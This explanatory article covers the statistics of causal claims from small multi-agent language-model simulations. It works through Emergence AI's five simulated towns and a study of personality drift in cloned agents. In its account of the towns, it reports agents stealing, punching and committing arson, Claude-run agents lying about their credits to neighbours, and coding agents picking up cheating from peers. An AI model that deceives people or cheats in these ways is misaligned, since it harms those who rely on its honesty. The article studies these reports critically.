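# Causal inference from small multi-agent simulations of language model behaviour

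## Runs, agents and causal questions

A multi-agent simulation places several software agents, each running on a large language model, in a shared setting and lets them act on it and on one another. Some researchers use such simulations to study how people might behave in markets, online forums or small towns. Others study the agents themselves, asking whether they cooperate, copy one another, cheat or drift from their instructions. A single run can need hundreds or thousands of calls to a model, which takes time and money, so comparisons often rest on a handful of runs per variant and sometimes on one. Even so, the conclusions are often causal, such as "the agents cooperated because they could talk".

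### The parts of a simulation

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into four parts: environment, agents, engine and evaluation. The environment is the shared world, with rules about what each agent can observe and what happens when it tries to act. An agent is a language model with standing instructions, a persona (usually), a memory that stores past events and feeds some of them back into the prompt, and a procedure for reasoning before acting. Many agents also have tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a file editor. The engine divides time into turns, chooses which agents are active, and runs them one after another or all at once. Evaluation covers the questions researchers ask agents during the run and the statistics they compute at the end.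 The paper's accompanying software saves the settings, the random seeds and a log of events for every run.

A run here is one execution of a simulation from start to finish. A condition is a version of the simulation defined by the factor the researcher sets, such as whether agents can talk. A configuration is one exact combination of model, prompt wording and settings under which the researcher runs a condition, so a single condition such as "agents can talk" has a great many possible configurations. A trace is the log of what one agent saw, wrote and did during a run.

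### Potential outcomes

Suppose ten agents live in a village beside a lake. Each simulated day, every agent decides how many fish to catch, and the lake slowly restocks. The run ends after thirty days. The researcher wants to know whether giving the agents a public message board leaves more fish in the lake.

Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) sets out the standard way to state a causal question, building on work by Donald Rubin. Each unit u has two potential outcomes: Y<sub>t</sub>(u), the result if the unit gets the treatment, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u), the result if it gets the control. The causal effect on that unit is the difference, Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), so it is always relative to some alternative. For example, the effect of a board compared with no board is a different quantity from the effect of a board compared with a weekly meeting. Holland's "fundamental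 problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit.

Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, count the ability to rerun a scenario with the intervention switched on or off as a main advantage of simulation, since a real online discussion unfolds only once. Rerunning a simulated village does not remove the problem, however, because the second execution is a new run that differs from the first by chance as well as by the board. Holland's own illustration is a light switch. Flicking it seems to reveal both outcomes because we trust the light to stay as it was unless someone touches the switch. If the light has been going on and off by itself, we learn little from one flick. Simulations with language models are closer to this second case, because their results also vary without any intervention.

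The researcher can estimate the average effect over many villages instead of the effect for one. If the researcher runs each version four times, the lake might end up with 62, 48, 71 and 55 fish with the board, and 50, 66, 41 and 47 without it. The averages are 59 and 51, so the estimated effect is 8 fish. Running each version only once could have shown anywhere from 30 more fish with the board to 18 fewer. Even these eight runs don't settle whether the board has an effect. There are 70 ways to split the eight results into two groups of four, and 20 of them give a gap of at least 8 fish in one direction or the other, so a gap this large would appear about 29% of the time even if the board did nothing. With three runs per version there are only 20 possible splits, and even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in ten.

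Repeating runs addresses chance variation, while random assignment addresses systematic differences between the groups being compared. On a real platform, communities may adopt stricter rules because they already have more trouble, so trouble can accompany strict rules without being caused by them. Goyal and colleagues point out that in a simulation the researcher decides which runs get the intervention, and the agents' behaviour cannot influence that decision. This is true within the simulation, but the systems that run it can still introduce differences. If every run with the board takes place on Monday and every run without it on Friday, any change the provider makes to the model midweek will also separate the two groups. Randomising the order of the runs keeps such changes from being systematically associated with the board.

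### Interference and the unit of analysis

Four villages of ten agents produce forty fishing records per condition, but these count as forty observations only if there is no interference, meaning that one individual's outcome does not depend on which treatment others receive. The medical tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of infant feeding. One baby's weight does not normally change because another baby is breastfed, but it might in a crowded household, where a child with weaker immunity can pass infections to the rest. In the village, interference is intended, since the board is there to let one agent's words alter another's catch. Even without the board, the agents could affect each other's catch because all ten draw on one lake.

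Interference also makes "the outcome for agent 3 with the board" ambiguous. If the researcher could give or withhold access agent by agent, there would be 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns of access, and agent 3 might fare differently under each. Taking the whole run as the unit leaves two potential outcomes, the village with the board and the village without it. The agents' effects on one another are then part of the outcome and no longer a problem for the comparison. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, reduce each run to a single number and compare those numbers because the agents in a run share an evolving history. Counting the agents separately would be pseudoreplication, the treatment of dependent observations as independent ones. The runs must also be independent of one another. If a second run starts with files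 or memories left over from the first, the two are closer to one long run.

### Confounders and steps on the causal path

A confounder is something other than the factor of interest that differs between the compared conditions and could explain a difference in their results. Zheng and colleagues disclose a likely one in a footnote. They compared agents that had talked for thirty rounds with agents that had not, on several models. For DeepSeek-V3, the runs with conversation requested the provider's model as deepseek-chat, while the runs without it requested deepseek-v4-flash, and the researchers have no record of the exact revisions. A difference between those runs could therefore come from the conversation, a change of model, or both. Their main result avoids this problem because it uses a Qwen model that they served themselves.

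A village with a board will differ from one without in many other ways. Its agents will write more and carry longer memories, and by day twenty they may have agreed on customs. The board produced these differences, so they are steps on the path from cause to effect rather than confounders. Holland separates variables whose values are determined before exposure to the cause from those determined afterwards, which may themselves be effects of the cause. Zheng and colleagues accordingly treat the history and memory that conversation creates as pathways through which it acts, and their comparison measures its total effect.

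Correcting for such a step distorts the estimated effect. A researcher who compared only villages with equal numbers of messages would remove whatever part of the effect runs through messages. The comparison would also be biased, since a village that has a board but hardly uses it is unusual, perhaps because its agents quarrelled early.

Whether a difference between villages is part of the effect or a rival explanation can depend on the question. An agent that reads a board every morning makes more model calls per day. If the question is whether to install boards, this extra computation is part of their effect. But it is a rival explanation for the claim that communication saved the fish, so testing that claim requires a third village whose agents get the same number of calls and nothing to read.

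### Why runs with the same prompt differ

The most familiar source of variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score z<sub>i</sub>, and the software draws the next token with probability

P(i) = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T),

where T is the temperature. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, the less likely one wins four times in ten; at T = 0.5 it wins about three times in ten, and as T approaches 0 almost never. One such draw can separate "I will take two fish" from "I will take ten", and the answer then sits in the prompts of everyone who reads it.

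The order of turns matters as well. When the lake is nearly empty, the agent that fishes first gets what is left. Some engines shuffle the order each round. Others send all the requests at once and apply the actions as replies arrive, so network delays determine the order and no random seed controls it.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not make runs identical. Computers round after every addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the order of additions changes with the batch size, which depends on traffic. Engineers at Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions (*Defeating Nondeterminism in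 LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The type of processor has a similar effect, because different chips add numbers in different orders. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. At temperatures above 0, the rounding shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. According to *Beyond Reproducibility*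 (2026), this shift is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent's choice between two plausible actions would usually fall in that middle range.

The model itself may also have changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. They note that a fixed seed or a temperature of 0 can reduce variation within one version of a model but cannot guarantee that the provider still serves that version. Many changes go unannounced. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve particular models) for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of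 these were to models with openly published weights. At that rate, a three-month study has roughly a one in five chance of spanning a change. The rate varied widely between providers, however, with no changes detected at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and 2.2 a year at the host Fireworks.

Cooper and colleagues had a simpler version of the same problem. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so two batches of supposedly identical tests run on either side of midnight contained different text. They measured divergence of up to 37.6% between processors on prompts that would otherwise have shown none.

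Random sampling, shuffled turn order and server traffic mostly add similar noise to both conditions, and more runs will average it out. A new model version, a different chip or a changed date confounds the comparison unless it is spread equally across both conditions, and more runs on the same schedule will not remove the bias.

### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. It seems to offer a way around Holland's problem, since a researcher could hold chance constant by running the village with and without the board on the same seed. Epidemic modellers use this method, which they call common random numbers. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, cut the number of simulations needed for a given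 precision more than tenfold in some applications.

The gain depends on each random draw being used for the same event in both runs, and reusing a seed does not ensure that. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated vaccine with zero efficacy. The vaccine should leave the epidemic unchanged, but the program makes an extra draw for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked. Each extra draw shifts all later draws by one, so different people fall ill. In the village, the first post on the board also shifts the draws, so the random number that would have determined agent 2's catch now picks a word in agent 1's message.

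Buffalo and colleagues address this by computing each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent i meets agent j on day 5", so that extra events elsewhere cannot change it. With text, this helps only up to the first differing word. A programmer could label a draw "agent 4, day 3, word 12", but after the two sentences diverge, their twelfth words have different candidates and different meanings, so sharing a random number does not make them the same event.

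Averages survive all this. Buffalo and colleagues are explicit that runs over independent seeds still estimate each condition's average correctly; what fails is the reading of one pair of runs as the same village with and without the board. The cost shows up in the variance of the estimated effect, which for M runs per condition is

[Var(Y<sub>t</sub>) + Var(Y<sub>c</sub>) − 2 Cov(Y<sub>t</sub>, Y<sub>c</sub>)] / M.

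Well-aligned draws make the covariance large and the variance of the difference small. After the texts diverge, there is little reason to expect much covariance, so the runs are roughly independent. The eight lake totals have sample variances of about 97 and 114 in the two conditions, which gives a standard error of 7.3 fish on an estimated effect of 8. Reducing the standard error to 2 fish would take about 53 runs per condition.

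### Existence, effect and mechanism

An existence claim is the claim that a behaviour can occur in a given setup. If the agents in one village post a fishing quota on the board and keep to it, a single run with an intact log establishes that this can happen. The run does not show how often it happens. It also does not show that the board caused it, because agents in a village without a board might have settled on a quota too.

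An effect claim is the claim that changing one factor changes an outcome, on average, in a given setup. It needs a matched control, which is identical except for the factor under test, and enough runs of both conditions to distinguish an effect from chance. An average effect does not show what happened in any particular village. Suppose a quota emerges in 12 of 20 runs with the board and 3 of 20 without. Goyal and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the board was necessary where a quota emerged. It is one minus the ratio of the two rates, here 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. The formula assumes that the board never prevents a quota that would otherwise have formed. If it sometimes does, 0.75 is a lower bound.

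A mechanism claim is that a factor changes the outcome through a particular process, for example that the board saves fish because agents can see what others catch. The average effect cannot establish this, because it would look the same if the board worked by reminding everyone that the lake is shared. The researcher has to interfere with the supposed process, for instance by keeping the board but hiding the catch figures. Another option is replay, in which the researcher restarts a recorded run just before a certain post, removes the post and generates everything after that point afresh. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an altered action changes the history behind later decisions, so an edit that leaves the rest of the record in place may miss the effect on the group. Chance also affects each replay, so the researcher needs several with the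 post and several without. A trace in which an agent cites the board as its reason suggests a mechanism worth testing, but does not test it.

All three kinds of claim raise the separate question of whether a result carries over to other models and settings. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that one change to a prompt's layout moved cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. They ask for modest checks where a simulation only suggests hypotheses, stronger ones for claims about mechanism, and the strongest where someone means to act on the result in the real world. Acting on a result in this way needs evidence from outside the simulation. Goyal and colleagues call their estimates "simulator-conditional", and would trust a simulator for policy only if its outcome rates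 come close to those of the real community both with and without the intervention.

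## Emergence World: five simulated towns and one reported run of each

In the spring of 2026 Emergence AI, an American company that makes AI agents for businesses, ran five simulated towns that differed in the language model controlling their residents. One town finished its run with no recorded crimes, while in another every agent was dead after about four days. The first account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, presents one run of each town. It appeared in May and drew wide press coverage.

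### How the towns worked

Each town had the same ten agents with fixed names and roles, including Kade, a risk researcher, and Flora, a resource strategist. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the full paper that followed in June, describes a map of more than 40 places, over 120 tools, and live weather and news from New York and beyond. Agents lose energy constantly and die if their energy reaches zero. They can recharge only at home, and recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and can earn more by pitching their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also ask each other for credits or steal them. A proposal becomes law with 70% support, and agents can also vote to remove another agent.

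The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software gave agents a tool for each. The instructions described punching or intimidating someone as one way for agents to restore their "influence", another need that runs down over time, but then said that physical violence is criminal.

Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town was due to run for 15 days. Emergence AI reported these results in May:

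| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Proposals | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (after about four days) | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | no votes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 98% |

The voting figures for the towns other than Claude's come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, which treated the percentages as the share of proposals that passed. Akkil and colleagues define the measure as the share of individual votes. The Claude town's 98% may overstate how far its agents agreed, because a proposal there passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, and opponents who had not yet voted by then would not have been counted. The town's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average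 of 5.7 per proposal.

### The unpublished runs

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" and says that specific numbers varied but each town's "qualitative macro-behavior" was consistent. It says its figures come from "one representative run". Neither the May report nor the June paper gives the number of runs, the range of results or a rule for choosing which run to show. Akkil and colleagues release logs only for the representative runs. In mid-June the public repository for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* linked to one replay per town, listed no other runs, and described the tool-call data as coming soon. Fuller release is feasible, at least for smaller simulations, since *Commons*, the project page of a survival game played by language models, offers raw data and behaviour logs for 60 experiments with 720 agents.

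A representative run can mislead even if the researchers choose it in good faith. If they pick the run that best fits their overall impression of each town, they leave out the odd ones, such as a Claude town with a feud or a Grok town that survived. Those runs would have shown overlap between the towns, so without them the five reported runs would look more distinct than five drawn at random. The researchers could have avoided this by deciding beforehand to report each town's first run, or the run with the median number of crimes, and by including the totals for the other runs.

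It is also unclear how similar two runs had to be to count as consistent. Akkil and colleagues labelled each town by hand from written definitions. They define "collapse" as fewer than half of the agents remaining operational before the 15 days are up. The GPT-5-mini town lost all ten agents and the mixed town lost seven, so both meet the definition, but neither got that label. The GPT-5-mini town was labelled "dysfunction without governance", which by definition requires an intact population. Labels applied this loosely could cover runs that went quite differently.

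The company adds a disclaimer: "We do not present these as causal claims about the underlying models." Akkil and colleagues repeat it in their limitations, but elsewhere they write that a high crime count under identical rules is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". The headlines mostly omitted this caution. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, has "Claude was the safest" in its headline and mentions neither the other runs nor the disclaimer. IBTimes UK made the causal claim in its title, *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*.

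In September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributed to the researchers the view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. The published log of the Grok town fits this explanation poorly, because the first punch came within hours of the start and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

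### Total crimes and crime rates

Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but its crime rate was no higher, because it ran for much longer. Its ten agents lived for 15 days, which makes 150 agent-days, so the rate was 683/150, or about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. Grok's town lasted four days, so it had at most 40 agent-days, and fewer if some agents died early. Its rate was therefore at least 183/40, or about 4.6.

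The four-day figure is approximate. Akkil and colleagues list activity in Grok's town on six calendar dates, which would fit a run of a little over four days that began in the evening. If all ten agents had lived through six full days, the rate would drop to about 3.

Comparing the towns over the same dates removes the difference in run length. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify every logged action, and published its daily running totals. By the end of the fourth date, it had flagged 315 violations in Grok's town and 131 in Gemini's. The classifier overcounts because it includes failed attempts and agents' later mentions of a crime. Scaling each figure by that town's final ratio of crimes to flags gives roughly 139 and 88, so Grok's town still has more crimes. The order reverses again per action, with violations making up 5.3% of actions in Gemini's town and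 4.6% in Grok's.

The right figure depends on the question. The total shows how much crime a town suffers in 15 days, and an early collapse is part of that answer. Measuring how prone the agents are to crime requires a rate, and the analyst has to decide whether an agent that acts more often has had more opportunity.

Exposure is also a simple explanation for why the mixed town's crime curve rose steeply and then flattened. The May report places the flattening at about the time that seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. Akkil and colleagues suggest instead that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the population developed "internal restraint".

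Even the raw counts are uncertain. For what appears to be the same run of the mixed town, the May report gives 352 crimes, the June paper 237 and the unaudited classifier 600. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The counting rules could therefore explain differences between towns of less than a factor of two, but not the contrast between hundreds of crimes and none.

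Counting the 183 crimes in Grok's town as separate observations would be pseudoreplication, because the first victim hit back within the same minute and chains of retaliation followed. The published data cover one run of that town, so they provide one observation for any claim about what Grok towns usually do.

### What a zero supports

The Claude town's record invites the conclusion that towns of Claude agents do not have crime. Let p be the probability that a run of this town has at least one crime. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are free of crime is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

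p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

One crime-free run puts the upper bound on the share of Claude towns with some crime at 95%. If 19 out of 20 such towns had some crime, a single run would still have a one in twenty chance of being crime-free. Three crime-free runs lower the bound to 63%, and ten lower it to 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59.

Emergence AI may have several clean runs of the Claude town, but consistent macro-behaviour does not imply that it does. Akkil and colleagues labelled this town "stable deliberative governance", which allows violations "at or near zero", so a run with two thefts could have received the same label.

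The formula also assumes that nobody chose the run for its result. Suppose half of all Claude towns have some crime and the company ran five towns. There is a 97% chance that at least one would have no crime, and the researchers might well report that run as the best illustration of a stable town.

The length of the run does not make up for the lack of repeats, because later days in a town depend on earlier ones. The Claude town went 150 agent-days without a crime, which is good evidence that crime was rare in that town, given how it developed. Its agents ratified twelve measures on the first day, including a reputation scheme and a tax on inaction, and then lived with them for two weeks. If one Claude town in five started badly and slid into a feud, we could not tell from the log of a peaceful one.

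The count of zero crimes covers only punches, thefts and arson. Akkil and colleagues also checked agents' pleas of poverty against the credit ledger. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits announced that it had none and was about to shut down. This was the highest count in any town, and they describe the Claude town as potentially "the worst at honesty". Like the crime ranking, this ranking does not adjust for differences in agent-days between towns. Grok's town had 4 such cases in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10 per agent-day, compared with 0.12 in the Claude town. A plea sent to five neighbours is also counted five times. The Claude town's 29 raw deception flags came from about six episodes, and 11 of the flags were from declared experiments in spreading false claims.

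### What changes along with the model

Akkil and colleagues describe the underlying model as the "sole experimental variable". They held the map, roles, rules and starting credits constant, and started all five towns on the same date with the same news and weather. But a model is a bundled treatment, because swapping it changes many things at once, any of which could affect crime.

Crime totals depend partly on how well agents stay alive. GPT-5-mini's agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and an agent that dies in the first week commits no crimes in the second. The low total in that town may reflect incompetence more than restraint.

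Models also differ in how many actions they take and which tools they find. At least three agents used 77% of the standard tools in Gemini's town, 73% in Claude's, 56% in Grok's and 21% in GPT-5-mini's. This matters for crime because the software does not always show agents every tool. It offers punching and intimidation when an agent's recent reasoning makes them seem relevant, so a model that writes about its neighbours more calmly may rarely be offered them.

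The settings also varied between models. Each model ran at its provider's default temperature and context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the Grok version did not reason before answering. The prompts differed slightly, because each included the name of the model that powered the agent's "brain".

These factors are a problem for the claim that Claude is more law-abiding than Grok, but not for someone choosing a model to run this particular town, because they all come with the model. Testing the claim would require several runs of each town with free energy for everyone, the three crime tools always in view, the same number of actions per agent each day, and no mention of the model's name. If the Claude towns still had far less crime, restraint would be a much better explanation than it is now.

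A further set of runs should drop the line that presents punching as a source of influence. Ye and colleagues found that the same layout change can affect one model a great deal and another hardly at all, which suggests that this line could change the ranking.

### Whether Claude agents learned crime from their neighbours

The May report's strongest claim is about the mixed town. Agents running on Claude committed crimes there but not in their own town, which the company takes to suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews article *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, also reported that Claude agents contributed to the mixed town's crime.

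The June paper records little crime by the residents that ran on Claude. Only two of the ten did, Kade and the community anchor Lovely. Lovely committed no violations. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, which ran on Gemini and had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

In the all-Claude town, Kade had a clean record over 1,826 actions, less than half the 4,122 Kade took in the mixed town. If Kade's dispositions and circumstances were the same in both towns, and such an episode happens once in 4,122 actions on average, we would expect 0.44 episodes in 1,826 actions and a 64% chance of seeing none. The other nine agents also had clean records, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger. If all ten acted as often as Kade, and the true rate is one episode in 8,168 actions, as observed for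 the two Claude agents in the mixed town, the chance of no episode in the whole all-Claude town is about 11%. These figures are rough because they rest on a single episode and treat actions as independent.

Kade's circumstances did differ, of course, and in several ways at once:

- **Threat.** Nobody burned any homes in the all-Claude town, so that run contains no evidence about how its agents would have reacted to arson.
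- **Scarcity.** Agents can recharge only at home, and a fire keeps everyone out of a building for four hours. Arson therefore threatens an agent's survival as well as its property.
- **The number of Claude agents.** Two agents are far short of the seven votes needed to pass a sanction, whereas ten can easily do so.
- **Company.** The other eight residents ran on three different models, with other habits of speech and other ways of responding to requests.

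Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than copying. Kade stole only from the neighbour that had burned its home, whereas an agent that had absorbed a norm of theft might be expected to steal from neighbours who had done it no harm. Copying is still possible, since controlled experiments with teams of coding agents show that agents can pick up cheating from peers.

The norm in the mixed town is also unclear. Flora and Mira, another Gemini agent, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count, so Kade would have stolen very little if it had followed most of its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' lower violation rate there (0.4% of actions, against 4.6% in their own town) to the "low-violation majority" around them, but they describe the same town as a "high-violation majority" when discussing the Claude agents.

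The Grok agents' roles might also explain their improvement. Each role in the mixed town went to one model, and Grok had only three of the ten. Roles, or the histories that resulted from them, seem to have mattered a good deal, since violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 0.6% of those of Anchor, the conflict mediator, although both ran on Gemini.

The following runs would begin to separate these explanations. Kade and Lovely run on Claude in every town and always have access to the crime tools. The outcome is the number of crimes the two commit in a run.

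| Town | Other eight residents | What the researcher sets | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude | Nothing further | – |
| Threat | Claude | The software burns Kade's home on fixed days, but Kade can recharge elsewhere | Threat, against the baseline |
| Scarcity | Claude | Credits are as scarce as they were for Kade and Lovely in the mixed town | Scarcity, against the baseline |
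| Quiet mixed | Three other models | The other eight have no crime tools | Fewer Claude agents and different company, against the baseline |
| Witness | Three other models | As in the quiet mixed town, plus scripted crimes among the eight; Kade and Lovely are safe and know it | Seeing crime, against the quiet mixed town |

The quiet mixed town still changes both the number of Claude agents and the models they live with. Repeating it with five and then eight Claude agents would show whether the number matters, and keeping two Claude agents while changing the other models would show whether those models matter. Akkil and colleagues say that their platform can already stage shocks such as sudden scarcity, so most of these conditions should not need new features.

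Researchers should start one town of each kind on the same day, so that they all get the same live news, and then repeat this set many times. The two Claude agents should also take different roles in different sets. Kade, the risk researcher, is instructed to take risks that others avoid, which may make it an unusual resident whatever model it runs on.

Replaying the run repeatedly from just before the second fire at Kade's home, with and without the fire, would show whether the fire made the thefts more likely. Because all the replays would share the same first days, they would not show whether Claude agents in general behave this way.

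### Existence claims, and what every run could add

A hand-picked run can still show that a behaviour is possible, because the run happened. In this setup, ten Claude agents can keep each other alive for 15 days without a punch, theft or fire, even as some of them lie about their credits. A town of Grok agents can die out within days. A town of Gemini agents can commit hundreds of crimes without any of them dying. An agent running on Claude can steal from a neighbour that has burned down its home. Readers can check each of these claims from the logs of the representative runs alone.

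One run per town is not enough to support the claim by Akkil and colleagues that the towns "converge to qualitatively distinct attractor states". An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from a range of starting points, and a single run has only one starting point.

The choice of model may still have a large effect, and Emergence AI may already have the evidence for it. A few runs of each town can be convincing when the differences are as large as ten survivors against none. Suppose the company ran each town twice, and someone sorted the ten logs into five pairs by survival and crime without seeing the models' names. If the model made no difference, all five pairs would match the configurations by chance once in 945 attempts. With three runs of each town, a perfect sorting into threes would happen by chance about once in 1.4 million attempts.

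For that argument to work, the company would have to publish every run it started, including any it abandoned, and fix the measures used for sorting before anyone saw the results. It would also need to spread the runs of different towns over the same dates. The effect claim would then be that replacing one of these models with another, along with everything that comes with it, changes survival and crime in this town under these instructions. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions of each developer's models to keep costs down, and they caution that the flagship versions might behave differently. A second season announced in the repository is set to use newer models, including a reasoning version of Grok.

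## Identical agents that stop being independent

Publishing several runs of each town would guard against a chance result in a single run, but a researcher with eight runs of eight agents must still decide whether to count 8 observations or 64. Zheng and colleagues argue for 8. They made identical copies of one model, let some of them talk for 30 rounds, and found that talking changed their answers to a personality questionnaire unrelated to anything they had discussed.

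### Eight copies and a budget

In each run, eight agents with the same model (Qwen3-122B), system prompt and settings form a committee that must divide a budget among five areas. In the Greenfield scenario, the budget is a $10 million community grant, and in Riverton it is $5 million to help a manufacturing firm introduce AI. In some conditions, half of the agents also receive one private brief and the other half receive another. The two briefs stress different values, such as education in one and wellbeing and green space in the other. The agents are otherwise identical at the start.

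The software keeps the two halves apart and pairs agents at random for conversation within each group of four. Each pair exchanges six messages per round. Another model call then updates each agent's memory, which feeds into its later prompts. Each agent therefore talks only to copies of itself that were given the same brief.

Before and after the 30 rounds, the agents fill in the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire designed for people. They rate each item from 1 to 5, which gives a score for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores:

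d = Σ<sub>f</sub> |after<sub>f</sub> − before<sub>f</sub>|

For example, one Riverton agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5, while its other scores didn't change, so its drift was 1.5. A run's drift is the average over its eight agents.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and talk | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
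| Brief only | 5 | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| Talk only | 5 | 2.413 | 1.363 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.188 | 0.979 |
| Brief and solo writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |

In a sixth condition, all eight agents read the same brief and could talk to anyone. This condition differs from the first in both the briefs and the grouping, so Zheng and colleagues don't use it to draw conclusions about the grouping.

The main comparison subtracts "brief only" from "brief and talk". Both conditions use the same briefs, so the difference is the total effect of 30 rounds of talk. This effect is 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale.

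Among agents without briefs, talk raised drift by 1.225 in Greenfield (p = 0.018) and by 0.383 in Riverton (p = 0.61) ("talk only" minus "neither"). Among agents that talked, briefs lowered drift by 0.733 in Greenfield and raised it by 0.262 in Riverton ("brief and talk" minus "talk only"), although the Riverton increase could easily be chance.

The remaining subtraction, "brief only" minus "neither", is meant to isolate the effect of the brief. The results, −0.425 and −0.267, probably reflect noise in the questionnaire rather than a brief making an agent's personality more stable. The agents answered at a temperature of 0.7, so an agent asked the same question twice often gives two different ratings. Drift counts changes in either direction as positive, so these differences never cancel out, and runs in which nothing happened still show a drift of about 1. Agents in the brief-only runs also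 saw an identical prompt both times, with the brief already in it. The subtraction therefore compares two amounts of noise, and the noise was slightly lower when the prompt contained a brief.

Talk could have raised drift in the same way, by making answers more erratic without shifting them. Zheng and colleagues checked this by restoring the saved agents and asking the questions again at temperature 0. Drift fell to exactly zero in the brief-only runs but was 1.227 and 1.094 in the runs with talk, so the talk had changed the model's most likely answers.

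### Pseudoreplication

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes a biologist who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates in one metre of water and in ten. The biologist sinks all eight bags of leaves for each depth at a single spot. A significant difference between the two sets shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert reviewed 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

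Taking more samples from the same units makes the problem worse. In another of Hurlbert's examples, a field has two halves with slightly different numbers of beetles, 52 and 50 per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that does nothing to beetles. With 3 samples from each half, the researcher will find a significant effect 6% of the time using a standard test at the 5% level. With 300 samples from each half, this rises to 88%, because the larger sample makes it easier to detect the original difference between the halves. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

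In a simulation, the runs correspond to the plots and the agents to the samples. One run where agents talk to each other and one where they don't will differ a little by chance. With enough agents in each run, that difference will almost always be statistically significant in a test that treats each agent as an independent observation.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise whole hospitals. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a risk score for heart patients, with 38 hospitals and 22,473 patients. Doctors followed the guidelines for 77.3% of patients in hospitals that used the score and 75.3% in the others. An analysis that accounted for the grouping of patients by hospital gave p = 0.56, but treating the patients as independent would have given p < 0.001.

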